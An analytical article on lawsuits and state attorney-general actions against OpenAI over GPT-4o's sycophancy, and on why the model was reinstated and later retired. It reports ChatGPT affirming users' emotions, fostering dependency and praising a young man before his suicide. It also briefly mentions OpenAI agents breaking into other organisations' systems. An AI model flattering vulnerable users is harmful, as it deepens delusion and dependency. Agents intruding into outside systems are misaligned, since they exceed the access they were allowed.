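In the filing, the lawyers allege that OpenAI designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails" and failed to warn people of the risks. They say ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency through features including memory, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the suits, attributes these features specifically to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

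The claim about testing rests partly on OpenAI's admission that its launch process had no sycophancy test before the April 2025 rollback. OpenAI ran other safety tests, so the admission does not show that its testing as a whole was unreasonable. It also does not show that a sycophancy test would have prevented any of these deaths.

Proving that ChatGPT caused harm will be harder than proving what it wrote. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, quotes the farewell in which ChatGPT praised Shamblin on the morning of his death. The transcript, if accurate, is damning evidence about the model's behaviour. A court would still have to decide how far that behaviour contributed to his death, and the same question arises in each of the other cases.

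OpenAI has called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and says it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognises distress. Its main legal argument is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If OpenAI wins the argument, the families can still sue for negligence but will need to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Its decision to launch the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts could then matter more in any case involving that version.

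The proceedings have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. By 1 December he had 33 suits before him, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI also failed to stop a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The suit can continue, but this is not a finding that ChatGPT provoked the killing.

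One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that his son's conversations about suicide began in late March, more than a month after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, a later model also failed a vulnerable teenager, even though OpenAI had by then published better scores on self-harm and mental health.

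### Action by state attorneys general

Forty-two attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to OpenAI and 12 other AI companies about sycophancy while GPT-4o was still on sale. Their letter, dated 9 December 2025, demanded that the companies "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. Inside Investigator reports that the letter defines a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval".

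The officials wanted safety testing, clear warnings to consumers and procedures for recalling a product. They asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The demand for recall procedures is especially relevant to GPT-4o because OpenAI had shown in April 2025 that it could withdraw a version within days, but had no public rule on when it must do so.

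Florida, one of the signatories, sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction. While the case continued, the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. Uthmeier's view is that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

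Sycophancy played only a small part in the request. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Uthmeier relied on cases of OpenAI's agents breaking into other organisations' systems, such as the Hugging Face breach. Uthmeier also asked the court to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, and objected to its human-like manner, including its use of "I". Those complaints would apply to GPT-4o, but ChatGPT had stopped offering that model to subscribers seven months earlier.

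On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. To prove that, they would need evidence of OpenAI's intentions, so internal records of why it launched the April update and brought back GPT-4o could matter a good deal.

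### Did OpenAI repeat its April mistake?

On the day OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, it published test results in which the model was much more sycophantic than its replacement. About a day later, it agreed to put GPT-4o back on sale because customers missed it. The case against OpenAI starts with this timing. The company had let users' enthusiasm outweigh its testers' doubts in April, and now it let that enthusiasm outweigh a test result.

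In OpenAI's defense, its May promises were about launches and did not commit it to withdrawing every older model that did badly. But OpenAI had also said in April that it would steer GPT-4o itself away from sycophancy, and a promise to fix a model matters more if customers can still buy it. Restoring access was also a new decision to offer the model, even though the software was old.

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August after users asked for it, customers had to pay and select it from a menu, while everyone else got GPT-5 by default. Far fewer people were exposed to GPT-4o than in April, when OpenAI had changed the model for everybody with little explanation. From September, OpenAI also sent some sensitive messages to safer models.

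The trouble with relying on choice is that the people most at risk may be the keenest to choose. Suppose that the 0.15 per cent of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, showed signs of emotional attachment were 50 times as likely as others to seek out GPT-4o. Their share of its users would then be:

(0.0015 × 50) ÷ (0.0015 × 50 + 0.9985 × 1) = 0.07, or 7 per cent

The figure of 50 is invented, but putting a risky model behind a menu generally reduces the number of people who use it and raises the proportion who are vulnerable. Seven per cent of 100,000 users would be 7,000 people.

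It is also doubtful how well informed the choice was. Subscribers had to look in a different model's system card to find GPT-4o's sycophancy score, and someone the chatbot has convinced that they are a genius is poorly placed to judge whether it flatters them. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, told the Journal that many people were "still in their delusion". Most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions that his group had collected involved GPT-4o. However, the group hears only from people who seek it out, and GPT-4o was the default model for much of the period.

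Removing a model suddenly harms users, so OpenAI was right to give them a transition in August, but that harm does not justify leaving the transition open-ended. OpenAI could have immediately set an end date, shown the sycophancy score beside the model's name and stopped new subscribers from choosing it. Existing users would have kept their access for the same six months, with a better idea of what they were using and when their access would end.

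### Why OpenAI withdrew it

People with knowledge of the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer models. The January announcement did not mention this reason. The Journal's account is the best evidence that safety mattered in the decision, though its sources are unnamed and the word "partly" allows for other motives.

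Evaluations alone cannot explain why OpenAI decided in January to withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI had known since at least August 2025 that the model was more sycophantic than its replacement, and Altman acknowledged the harm in October. No new test result that would explain the timing has become public.

Lawyers for the plaintiffs credit their lawsuits for the retirement. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the families, also said that OpenAI should have acted sooner. The dates give the lawyers' claim some support, because OpenAI announced the retirement 13 days after the attorneys general's deadline and one day before the hearing on coordinating the lawsuits. But the hearing was about procedure, and withdrawing the model would not have helped OpenAI there. OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o three months before Shamblin's parents sued, so litigation may have strengthened its wish to retire the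 model but probably did not create it. Retiring GPT-4o could limit future claims about it but would not affect existing ones.

There is little evidence on cost. VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.1 was more capable than GPT-4o at lower or comparable API prices, but API prices are not a measure of running costs. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $24 million a year, and OpenAI would lose only the revenue from those who cancelled. OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used, which is plausible for any company that has to maintain several models.

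Usage is the explanation for the timing that best fits the record. Altman had said in August that usage would guide the decision, and OpenAI gave in to a large protest that month even though it had the sycophancy score. By January most people had moved to GPT-5.2, so another protest would do the company less harm.

OpenAI might well have retired GPT-4o in February even if the model had never been sycophantic. It retired GPT-4.1 the same day, though that model had caused no comparable scandal, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, only four months after its launch. Safety was an additional reason to end GPT-4o's unusually long run, but the public evidence cannot show that it was the decisive one. OpenAI also continued to sell the 2024 versions of GPT-4o to developers.
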